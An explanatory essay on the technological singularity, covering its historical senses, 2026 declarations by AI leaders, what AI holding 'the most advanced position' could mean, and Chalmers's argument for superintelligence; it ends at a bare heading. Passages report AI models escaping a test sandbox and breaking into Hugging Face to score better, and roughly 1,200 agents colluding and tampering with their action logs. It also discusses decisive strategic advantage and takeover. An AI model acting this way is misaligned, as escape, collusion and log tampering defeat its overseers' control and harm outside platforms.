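# Would a technological singularity put artificial general intelligence in the most advanced position, and when?

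## What a technological singularity is

The technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which technology advances so fast that history no longer follows its past pattern. In most versions, the cause is artificially intelligent machines that do research, including research on better machines. Writers have applied the word "singularity" to technology since the 1950s. In 2026, several leaders of AI companies said the period had begun or was close, though they did not all mean the same thing by the word.

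Asking whether a singularity would put artificial general intelligence in the most advanced position, and when, runs together four claims:

- Machines reach general human ability.
- They speed up their own improvement.
- They go on to surpass people by a wide margin.
- They come to hold the top position.

Someone can accept any of these and reject the next. Machines could match people at everything and then improve no faster than an ordinary technology such as cars. They could speed up research but stop improving slightly above the level of the best human scientist. They could also far surpass everyone and still work for whoever owns the data centres. The order could vary too, since a system that is excellent at programming but poor at much else might accelerate AI research well before any machine had general human ability.

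Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that matches or surpasses people across most or all cognitive tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not AGI, because it cannot draft a contract or plan a trip. The definition leaves some things open, such as whether "people" means typical adults or the best experts, and forecasters who choose differently can predict dates that are years apart. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Neither definition requires the machine to be conscious. Speed alone might be enough to turn AGI into superintelligence. A machine that thought like a person but a million times faster would do a year of thinking in about thirty seconds.

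### Where the senses come from

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam described an earlier conversation with John von Neumann, another mathematician and a pioneer of computing, about how technology and human life were changing ever faster. It seemed to them that this change was approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam did not mention thinking machines in his account of the conversation.

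In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", and that human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

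Most later arguments derive from that passage. It starts with a machine already far more intelligent than people, so it does not explain how anyone would get there from human-level intelligence. Its "unquestionably" also depends on the assumption that better designers keep finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find. The philosopher David Chalmers later reconstructed the argument premise by premise, and another philosopher, David Thorstad, has criticized it largely on the grounds that improvements get harder to find.

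Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the term. In a 1983 magazine piece, he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that the technology to create such intelligence would arrive within thirty years and added: "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." He accepted something like Good's explosion, but also concluded that forecasters cannot work out what a superintelligence would do, because that requires thinking as well as it does. Similarly, a novelist cannot write a realistic character who is far cleverer than the novelist. This limit on prediction would hold even if the change were slow. Vinge would not count upheaval from some other technology as a singularity unless it involved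 superhuman intelligence.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, took up the term in the 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil argues that information technology has long improved exponentially, so forecasters can extend the trend to predict when AI will reach a given level. On this basis, Kurzweil predicts human-level AI around 2029 and the singularity around 2045, by which time people will multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with machines. A billionfold increase is about thirty doublings, which steady exponential growth would eventually produce without an intelligence explosion.

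The other uses of the word "singularity" come from a narrower one in mathematics. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that the name refers to the point at which a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity. On a graph, such a curve climbs ever more steeply towards a vertical line, called an asymptote, and never crosses it.

### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

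Many fast-growing curves have no such point. Suppose three quantities all start at 1 and double in the first year. The linear one adds 1 every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The exponential one doubles every year. The hyperbolic one takes half as long for each doubling as for the last, so its first three doublings take a year, six months and three months.

| To reach | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
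|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 8 | 7 years | 3 years | 1 year 9 months |
| 1,024 | 1,023 years | 10 years | 2 years less 17 hours |
| 1,048,576 | about a million years | 20 years | 2 years less 1 minute |

The hyperbolic column follows the formula 2/(2 − t), where t is the time in years. The singularity is at t = 2, where the formula divides by zero. No real quantity becomes infinite, so a model of AI progress or of the economy that has a vertical asymptote must fail by the date of the asymptote. Something has to run out before then, whether chips, energy or ideas.

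No date in the exponential column is special. Observers in year 3 and year 17 both see the quantity double over the next twelve months, and to both the past looks flat and the future steep. An exponential trend never reaches a singularity in the mathematical sense, though people often say "exponential" when they mean explosive.

### Why the senses conflict

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. He did so in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded. An entry on the discussion site LessWrong matches the schools with Kurzweil, Vinge and Good respectively.

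In their modest forms, the three views are compatible. Someone can believe that change is speeding up, that minds better than human ones would be hard to predict, and that such minds could help build their successors. The strong forms conflict. The strong version of accelerating change holds that technology follows smooth, typically exponential curves, which make the future predictable, and Kurzweil extends those curves past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines. But if Vinge is right, nobody can forecast past that arrival. Good's view implies that progress would then outpace the old trend, because smarter minds would be doing the research, so a forecast based on that trend would be too low. Good and Vinge are also in some tension, since anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion already claims to know something about what happens after smarter-than-human machines arrive.

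So evidence for one sense may not support another. Decades of smooth improvement in computer chips support Kurzweil's sense, but they don't show that a break is coming and could even be cited as grounds for doubting one. Journalists tend to conflate the senses. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, for example, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) attributes to Kurzweil the idea of an unmistakable break after which technological progress becomes impossible to predict, which is much closer to Vinge's sense.

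Thorstad uses a more general form, which he takes from Amnon Eden and colleagues. A singularity hypothesis is the claim that a particular quantity will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will lead to a break in human history. The quantity might be the intelligence of the best machines, the pace of science or the size of the economy. "Accelerating" can mean exponential growth, where the quantity adds more each year but its percentage growth stays the same, or hyperbolic growth, where the percentage itself rises. Nobody can check a claim about a singularity unless it specifies what is growing and what the break is.

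### The declarations of 2026

Several of the 2026 announcements fail that test. Kahn (2026) collected a number of them in *Welcome to the singularity*, written for *Fortune* magazine. Elon Musk wrote in January that "we have entered the singularity" and gave no definition. Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe, told their investors in August that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January, but admitted that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked".

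Stripe did give figures. Incorporations through its service for founding companies more than doubled, new sign-ups rose 50% from the year before, and the median new customer of 2026 was earning 50% more than the median new customer of 2025 had at the same stage. Business formation has therefore jumped, but one jump does not establish acceleration. The increases would have to keep growing over several years, and a single good year looks much the same whether a plateau or an explosion follows.

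Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, was more guarded. In May he closed Google's developer conference by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity". A few hours later, in an interview with Albergotti (2026), *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, he took the word to mean "the era that we're in" and pointed to AI agents that were starting to work, to coding, and to faster progress in parts of science and mathematics. The two remarks do not quite fit together, because the first implies that the singularity is still ahead and the second that it has already begun. He was clearer at a June event described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), where he said that in ten years' time people will realise that they were standing in the foothills now. He also said that AGI could have ten times the impact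 of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster, which works out at a hundred times the pace of change.

This claim describes accelerating change in Kurzweil's sense, with faster progress still to come. It will prove true if progress keeps accelerating from about 2026 to 2036, and false if progress levels off. Nothing observable in 2026 can show which will happen.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, went further on a podcast released on 25 July, saying "We are now, like, in the singularity" and "This is the moment." Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to do better on the test. News outlets explained Altman's claim differently. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has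 arrived* (2026) described the singularity as a threshold at which the technology can improve itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez described it as the threshold at which AI surpasses humans. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* described it as a point at which people can no longer keep up with AI as it improves itself.

Altman's June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, is a better guide to what he means. In it he wrote that humanity was already "past the event horizon". Although that phrase belongs to Vinge's school, Altman departs from the school by predicting what lies beyond the horizon. He expects that robots may be working in the physical world by 2027, and that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. His description of progress fits an exponential well: it "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards ...". He found only a "larval version"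 of self-improvement, in which people use AI tools to build better AI systems.

So Altman uses the term in the same sense as Kurzweil, and his statement is true if AI capabilities keep compounding. But it was then about equally true in 2020, because no point on a smooth exponential stands out as a "moment". The July remark is new information only if the rate of improvement has risen or the larval loop has matured into one that needs much less human work. One change that would count, which the essay mentions, is AI doing a decade's worth of research in a year or a month.

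The fullest definition came from Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. In May 2026, he published a short story that tried to imagine a positive singularity (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 458*). On 17 October, he told an International Monetary Fund audience in Bangkok that the singularity had started. His lecture, published two days later (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*), describes the singularity as a future in which AI drastically speeds up scientific and technical progress, until humans find it hard to keep up. Clark also gave a baseline, saying that research productivity has fallen in most countries for half a century while the number of researchers has grown. A lasting reversal of that decline would be a real break with the past, so his definition includes all three of Thorstad's parts.

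Clark's statement would be true if scientific output rose across many fields and kept rising. His evidence for this is uneven. Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years, but code is an input to research, and more of it may not lead to more discoveries. His examples from biology are viruses that researchers designed with AI and drugs that are still in trials, which take years however a drug was designed. The evidence from mathematics is by far the strongest. Clark cites AI work on the Navier–Stokes problem and the Jacobian conjecture, and Kahn adds that in October OpenAI put online 722 papers by an unreleased model, on more than 370 open problems. Some mathematicians expect to need months or even years to work through the proofs. This fits Clark's definition, which describes humans struggling to keep up, but so far only in mathematics.

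Clark quotes Vinge in support, but in his own definition he omits the condition that opens the quoted sentence, "When greater-than-human intelligence drives progress". He also does not think that Good's explosion has happened. In a conversation that Wisdom of Crowds published, Clark named 2028, if pressed, as the year when AI that designs its own successors would arrive.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney use the stricter sense, and on that basis they disagree with Altman. Their article for the university, *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), also starts from Vinge and draws two requirements from him: the system must improve itself repeatedly, and machine intelligence must exceed human intelligence. On the first, they point out that a language model's parameters, the numbers set during training, stay fixed once the model is in use. The model that broke into Hugging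 Face was identical afterwards and had learned nothing from the episode. To make a better one, people must start another training run, with new data and tens of thousands of chips.

The fixed parameters matter less than Riemer and Peter suggest. Good's machine designs a better machine rather than editing itself while running, so a sequence of frozen models could produce an intelligence explosion if each one designed the next. Riemer and Peter are more convincing when they observe that, although AI systems already generate training data and write some of the software around the models, humans always start the process. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's view is somewhere in between. The Week quotes him as seeing "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in systems that cannot yet learn continually, so that working with one is like having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first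 day at the job".

On the second requirement, Riemer and Peter deny that human and machine intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do, so in their view the question of which is more intelligent has no answer. If so, the claim that machines have surpassed us would be meaningless rather than false. The usual definition of superintelligence largely avoids this problem because it needs no common scale, only a large lead over humans in virtually every domain, each compared separately. By that standard, the uneven record Riemer and Peter describe does support their negative answer, since a system that fails at things children can do is not ahead in virtually every domain.

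Other sceptics understood a singularity in terms of human control over AI. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, and noted that OpenAI was able to shut its models down. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued similarly that people can still switch the systems off. But AI could escape human control without speeding up science, and a science boom of the kind Clark describes could happen with humans in charge throughout. Marcus also complained that none of the executives had said what they meant by "singularity". His complaint was fair to Musk and mostly fair to Altman; Clark gave his definition later.

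Clark and the Sydney scholars give opposite answers, but they disagree more about what "singularity" means than about the facts. Neither side holds that AI systems already design their successors unaided, so even by the most explicit of the declarations, a singularity in Good's sense is still in the future. The sign to look for is a generation of models that the previous generation designed with little human help.

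## Four meanings of "the most advanced position"

A generation of AI models could design its successors with little human help and still work for the company that trained it. Whether AI would then be in "the most advanced position" depends on what the phrase means. Someone who predicts that AI will dominate could mean any of four things, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

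| Meaning | Definition | What would show that an AI has it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability lead | Being better than any rival at cognitive tasks | It beats the best people and the best other systems on fresh tasks, and adding a person to its team does not help |
| Work share | The fraction of research or economic work that AI systems do | Output collapses without the AI systems and barely changes without the people |
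| Decisive strategic advantage | A lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world if it chose to | No rival or alliance of rivals could stop it |
| Final authority | The power to settle what is done and to overrule everyone else | When it disagrees with people, its decision stands and nobody can reverse it |

### How to test for each

A capability lead is the easiest to test for, because performance can be compared directly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) suggests giving the same research tasks to AI systems alone, people alone and mixed teams. If the mixed teams do best, people are still contributing something. The result applies only to the kinds of task tested. OpenAI's GPT-6, for example, fails some debugging tasks from the company's own research that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers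 an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026). A model that outperforms every person may also not lead its rivals, because another company may have an equally good one.

Work share depends heavily on what counts as work. At Anthropic, AI systems' share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. But in August 2026 they completed 26% of research and development with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. Chan, Winter and colleagues give both figures.

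Another figure of about 80% is easy to confuse with these. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic between August and October 2026. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. This 80% is a share of the increase in speed, not of the work. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, 80% of the increase is 0.8, or 40% of the present pace. Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR relied on most heavily in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

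A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, called the fraction of work done by AI a "relatively useless" measure, because having AI changes what work a company does. Suppose a team runs 100 experiments a month, and then AI agents run 900 more that nobody would have thought worth a person's time. AI now does 90% of the experiments, though people still do all the ones that mattered before. Asking what would happen without the AI gives a better answer here, since the team would lose only the 900 marginal experiments. But that test can fail when people and AI are both indispensable, because removing either makes output collapse and it makes little sense to divide the credit.

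Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore recommend tracking several indicators together, such as the number of human researchers, how they spend their time, and the share of research spending that goes to compute rather than people. Any one of these could be misleading on its own; the compute share, for example, would rise if chips became more expensive and nothing else changed.

A decisive strategic advantage is much harder to observe, because it concerns what its holder could do. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It did not conquer the world, and people still disagree about whether it could have. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry says that the advantage depends on its setting, so a technology that would have allowed world domination in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also says that domination may be harder to achieve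 than destruction, since it might require being safe from every existing or future attack. By that standard, an AI that could wreck civilisation but would not survive the retaliation would fall short. In practice it is easier to rule out such an advantage than to confirm one, because a single rival that could still retaliate effectively, or cut the power to the data centres, would rule it out.

An observer can tell whether an AI or its owners have final authority only when the two disagree. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies list the actions AI systems may take without human approval, and survey how far AI shapes major decisions about training and deployment. But AI systems may not follow the rules on such lists. In the Hugging Face incident, as Chan, Winter and colleagues describe it, roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to work separately coordinated through a makeshift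 message board and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. They evaded OpenAI's restrictions but did not gain final authority, because the company could still shut them down.

An AI could have final authority over one company or over everything. The established term for the global case is "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control major features of its domain. Either a superintelligent machine or a democratic world republic could be a singleton. A decisive strategic advantage would allow its holder to create a singleton by force, but the holder might decline to. The world's governments might also agree to set one up without anyone having such an advantage.

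### Leads without power

Chess engines have had a capability lead for about two decades. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and in the last major match between a person and a computer, in 2006, a program on an ordinary desktop computer beat Vladimir Kramnik, then the champion. The strongest engine in late 2026, Stockfish, has an estimated rating of about 3,650, while no person has ever reached 2,900. If the two rating scales were comparable, a person 750 points below Stockfish would score about one point in every 76 games against it. Yet people still control chess. They decide which competitions engines may enter, and the large chess websites ban players who secretly consult them.

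Chess supports the view that ability and power are separate, because winning at chess gives the winner no means of doing anything else. Mathematics supports it somewhat less well, since its results feed into other sciences. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months of 2026, including the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous problem in mathematics. AI systems are now clearly ahead of people at solving open problems.

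People still decided what the systems worked on and what happened to the results. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis working with the company's internal models. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI put about 4,000 problems to its model for its October release. The company published the prompts for only ten of the 372 results and has since withdrawn three proofs. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing time and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. At that price, whoever owns the model can choose whether to have a great deal of mathematics done.

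The work share in mathematics is less clear than the lead. Finding a proof is only part of the work, because someone must also understand and apply it. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) argues that once human mathematicians understood the ideas in the 372 results, they could do all sorts of new things with them. He takes this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to hand understanding and application to AI too. If people did hand them over, AI's work share would rise sharply without any change in who owned the models.

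It also matters which people have the authority. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the October release, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson has little sympathy for that sentence, though he wants mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better. The decision was OpenAI's. Mathematicians could lose influence over their subject to a company even if the AI itself has no authority.

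States and large firms are a more encouraging precedent for human control. No individual knows as much as a government or an oil company does collectively, yet a president or chief executive can redirect one. This shows that the less capable party can be in charge, but not that it could stay in charge however large the gap became. The people in an organisation think about as fast as its leader, and any of them can refuse an order, resign or expose wrongdoing. Chan, Winter and colleagues argue that existing checks on power work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. They also point out that if AI took over key functions of the state, anyone trying to seize power would need fewer people to cooperate.

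### An invented laboratory

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides building a frontier model into engineering and research. Suppose a laboratory has 40 employees and several thousand AI agents, and the agents do all the engineering and nearly all the research, including choosing the experiments. A board of five people can stop any of this work. This is well beyond what Anthropic reported for August 2026, but several companies are aiming for this sort of arrangement.

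To test for a capability lead, the employees write a set of new research problems and give them to the agents alone, to a human team and to a mixed team. The agents alone do best, so they have a lead over the staff in AI research. This result does not show whether they are also ahead of a rival laboratory's models, or better than the staff at other work, such as negotiating a lease.

The AI's work share is very high inside the laboratory, where its agents do 970 of the 1,000 research tasks in a month. Research would almost stop without the agents, but it would carry on without the 40 employees, at least until someone had to renew the contract for the chips. The same AI's work share across the whole economy might be close to zero.

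On these facts nobody has a decisive strategic advantage. The laboratory rents its data centres and buys its electricity, and the government of the country where it operates could close it down. If the research produced a weapon that no other country could counter, the advantage might belong to the board, or to a government that took the laboratory over, rather than to the AI that produced the weapon.

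Testing for final authority requires an order that the AI does not expect. Suppose the board tells the agents to stop all training, and engineers check the machines to confirm that it has stopped. If it has, the board has a working veto. A veto is not final authority, which means deciding what is done. If the agents write every report that the board reads, the five members can halt the research but cannot choose between directions they do not understand, so in practice the AI decides most of what the research consists of. Chan, Padarath and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. By that definition, the board has some control but little oversight.

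The 40 employees do only 3% of the tasks, but they may be the only people who can check the agents' work and tell the board what it means. A company that looked only at their share of the work might dismiss them as unnecessary and lose much of its ability to set its own direction.

The board may also have more power than any earlier board, even if it doesn't fully understand the research. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at research, and if they cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Five people who could direct even part of that effort would have far more influence than the head of a conventional laboratory. As AI does a larger share of the work, authority can therefore become concentrated in a few people, which is different from AI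 taking charge.

### Whether holding a position requires agency

One view is that an AI cannot hold the most advanced position unless it has goals of its own. To hold a position is to be able to use it for something, and a system without goals has nothing to use it for. The position then belongs to whoever directs the system, who will usually also take the profits. Similarly, a crane can lift more than any dock worker, but the company that owns it has the strongest position in the port. The definition of a decisive strategic advantage fits this view, because it refers to what the holder could do "if it chose to".

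Goals also affect what happens after someone gains a lead. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom argues that many of the factors that stop people from exploiting a decisive advantage do not apply to artificial systems. For example, most people would not bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but a machine with different goals might. The same lead could therefore be harmless or disastrous, depending on the goals of whoever holds it.

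The opposing view is that effects are enough. If an AI's outputs determine what happens and nobody can change them, people have lost control, whether or not the AI wants anything. Smaller effects can also occur without any AI aiming at them. For example, mathematicians might stop sharing promising problems because they expect someone else to use an AI to work on them within days, which would change how the field works.

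Taken literally, the effects view includes too much. A drought can ruin a country, but it doesn't hold a position. It seems to lack steering, since it doesn't adjust when people build a reservoir. An AI system that kept bringing about the same result, whatever people did to redirect it, would have steering. But such a system behaves as though it had a goal, so adding steering to the effects view brings back a minimal kind of agency that requires neither consciousness nor desire.

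If all advanced cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, Bostrom would count even those values, together with everyone who held them, as an "agency" and therefore as a singleton. He says the same of a self-enforcing moral code, provided that it spread everywhere and coordinated behaviour across the world. A code has no mind, so by this standard a network of AI systems and the rules connecting them could occupy the top position even if no system in the network had goals.

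Receiving the gains is different from making the decisions. Pension savers own shares in large companies and receive dividends, but they do not run the companies. Similarly, the owners of the hypothetical laboratory could receive all its profits while the AI made every decision and nobody could overrule it. The AI would then have final authority but no wealth. The crane comparison does not fit this case, because the port company can tell the crane what to lift.

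How much agency an AI needs therefore depends on which meaning is used. It needs none to lead in capability, as Stockfish shows, or to do a large share of the work, since power looms took over most weaving and have no agency. A decisive strategic advantage requires a holder that can choose whether to use it, but the holder could be a government equipped with AI. Final authority requires something that settles disputes. An AI with no ambitions of its own could hold that authority by following a fixed rule, if people had lost the power to change the rule.

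## The argument from human-level AI to superintelligence

People who expect AI to take the top position usually assume it will first become far more intelligent than any person. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) gave the most careful argument for that assumption. He broke Good's paragraph about the ultraintelligent machine into premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

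In this argument, "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

- Before long, there will be AI.
- Soon after AI arrives, there will be AI+.
- Soon after AI+ arrives, there will be AI++.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", which are events or choices that stop intelligent systems from using their ability to build more intelligent ones. Chalmers deliberately defines the timescales loosely, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. In 2010 he did not expect human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. So even if every premise is true, the argument gives little reason to expect superintelligence in any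 particular decade.

### Reaching human level and passing it

Chalmers offers two arguments that there will be AI. One is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it (simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour), and that such an emulation would be AI. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster.

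Critics have attacked every step of the emulation argument. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that people are more than machines, Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computer program could emulate human thinking, and John Searle and Ned Block argued that an emulation might have no mind. Chalmers largely avoids these objections. If the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary program can reproduce, as Penrose believes, engineers could build a machine that uses the same processes. And because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, a system that designed better machines without understanding anything would still count as intelligent. The remaining objection is that something non-physical helps run the brain and can't be copied. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but doesn't regard the question as settled.

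The evolutionary argument is weaker. Carl Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that intelligence might have evolved on only a tiny fraction of planets, and that any intelligent observers would still find themselves on one of them. Our own existence is therefore poor evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. Chalmers gave the argument a secondary role partly for this reason in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), though he agreed that the separate evolution of intelligence in animals such as octopuses gives it some support.

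The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible. Brain emulation isn't either, because emulating an ordinary brain more accurately doesn't make it more intelligent. So the main support for the first premise doesn't support the next. Chalmers expects that emulated researchers running on fast hardware would help find another method. This gap may not matter in practice, because the leading systems of 2026 come from machine learning, which Chalmers listed as a likely extendible method and which companies have extended many times.

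It was already hard to believe in 2010 that human intelligence is the highest possible, or the highest that people can build, since it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had just reached the ceiling. It is even harder to believe today, because AI systems are far ahead of people at chess and have solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

### The proportionality thesis

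The argument depends mostly on the step from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers supposes that people build a machine δ (delta) times as intelligent as they are, where δ is greater than 1. He assumes that if one designer is δ times as intelligent as another, it can build systems at least δ times as intelligent as those the other can build. The new machine can then build a successor at least δ times as intelligent as itself, and the successor can do the same. After n generations, the latest machine is at least δⁿ times as intelligent as people.

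Chalmers calls the assumption the proportionality thesis. It doesn't have to hold forever. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, 49 generations of 10% improvements or seven doublings are enough.

But returns might diminish. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% gain that leads to a 5% gain and then to a 2.5% gain. A machine on that path never gets far beyond human level, but slower declines lead to very different results:

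| Gains start at 10%, and each later gain is | Intelligence compared with the start |
|---|---|
| The same size as the one before | No limit; 100 times after 49 generations |
| 2% smaller than the one before | Levels off at about 130 times |
| 10% smaller than the one before | Levels off at about 2.7 times |
| Half the one before | Levels off at about 1.2 times |

So returns can diminish and still lead to superintelligence, if they diminish slowly enough. The time each generation takes also matters. On the 2% path, it takes about 144 generations to reach 100 times the starting level, which would take about 144 years at one generation a year.

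Chalmers supports the thesis mainly by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He considers the difference in their design ability relatively small, yet Turing helped to design the computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. Chalmers adds that more intelligent designers need not improve a system in small steps, because they can spot a promising design that is quite different from the current one and go straight to it. Even if intelligence itself stopped rising, he argues, a system that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project would be close to superintelligent through speed and numbers alone.

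### Defeaters

Chalmers divides defeaters into two kinds. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Motivational defeaters are a lack of desire to build more intelligent systems, or active efforts to prevent it. People might lose interest in AI or ban it, or an AI+ might decide that a more intelligent successor was not in its interests and might be able to stop others from creating one.

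Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind. When he discussed the subject at the West Point military academy, the question arose whether the US government might try to prevent such systems. The cadets and staff generally agreed that it would not, because prevention would only make a foreign power more likely to build them first.

Chalmers excludes cases where systems never had the ability to build better ones from his definition of "defeater", because counting anything that might prevent a singularity would make his conclusion trivial. But he admits that resource shortages could be classified either way. If AI research stalled for lack of chips, this could be read as refuting the proportionality thesis, or as a defeater preventing a singularity even though the thesis was true. The second reading saves the argument but makes it much less useful for predicting what will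 happen.

### What the 2012 commentators objected to

A philosophy journal published 26 responses to the article, and Chalmers counted about seven as wholeheartedly sceptical. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever-smaller improvements reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions rule this out because they require each machine to exceed the last by at least a fixed amount. That is logically correct, but McDermott can still deny that anyone will be able to build such a series, and Chalmers concedes that the premise is open to question.

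The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued that ordinary computers can never create machines of a more powerful computational class than their own, and so can never create a superintelligence. Chalmers's reply seems decisive. He argued that mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same class, so a machine in that class could still be far more intelligent than Einstein.

The economist Robin Hanson thought the conclusion was too weak to be interesting, because rising IQ scores and cultural progress would eventually produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers calculated that IQ scores, which have risen by about three points a decade, would rise by 90 points in three centuries at that rate. That gain might reach AI+, but it is far smaller than the gap between people and mice.

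Perhaps the best challenge to Good's argument came from an audience member at Berkeley, who replaced the ultraintelligent machine with a "superteacher", someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone expects this, so the form of Good's argument cannot be enough by itself. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better teachers, and that the capacity of the brain limits what any teacher can achieve. AI design seems to differ because a teacher has to start again with each new human brain, whereas an AI designer can change the system that does the learning. This removes one obstacle but does not show that better designers would produce proportionately better systems.

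Chalmers wrote that he was mildly disappointed none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, because he thought the prospects for a singularity might depend on it.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

One machine can be 10% more intelligent than another only if intelligence is a single quantity. Jesse Prinz and Chris Nunn, among others, doubt that general intelligence is a coherent concept. Dreyfus and others instead doubt that artificial systems will ever acquire much of it. Daniel Dennett argued that any scale of intelligence people devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers replied that such a scale would at least capture something people care about.

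Even Bostrom doubts that a single score could tell us what an AI can do. He wrote, as quoted in MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, that if we knew a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, we would still have no idea what it could do, because it might be superb at IQ test questions and not much else. In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed, Eric Drexler adds that standard definitions of superintelligence conflate learning with competence, though a system can have one without the other.

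Chalmers anticipated this kind of objection and restated the argument without mentioning intelligence. The new version requires an ability, G, that helps a system build successors with proportionately more of G. It also requires an ability, H, that people care about and that rises when G rises enough. G might be programming, and H might be some kind of scientific reasoning. If people can build a system with more G than they have, G will explode and H will rise as a result. Chess skill would not work as G, because a stronger chess player is no better at building chess engines.

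The restatement answers the objection that intelligence is not one thing. Thorstad accepts that it may do so, and MIRI finds it more plausible than Bostrom's formulation. H does not have to rise in the same machine as G. An AI that programs brilliantly but negotiates badly might still be able to write another that negotiates well. But the conclusion is now narrower, because only abilities that rise with G will explode, and nobody can work out which ones those are by reasoning alone.

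The argument also depends on an unresolved choice of scale. Gains can be "proportionate" only if there is a unit to measure them in, and Chalmers concedes that the argument fails on some scales. If each generation of machines is ten times as good as the last on one scale, it is only one point better on a logarithmic scale, so the same history looks explosive on the first and steady on the second. Chalmers asks for a scale that fits our intuitions about intelligence, but those intuitions are not much help with minds far beyond our own.

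### Bostrom's equation

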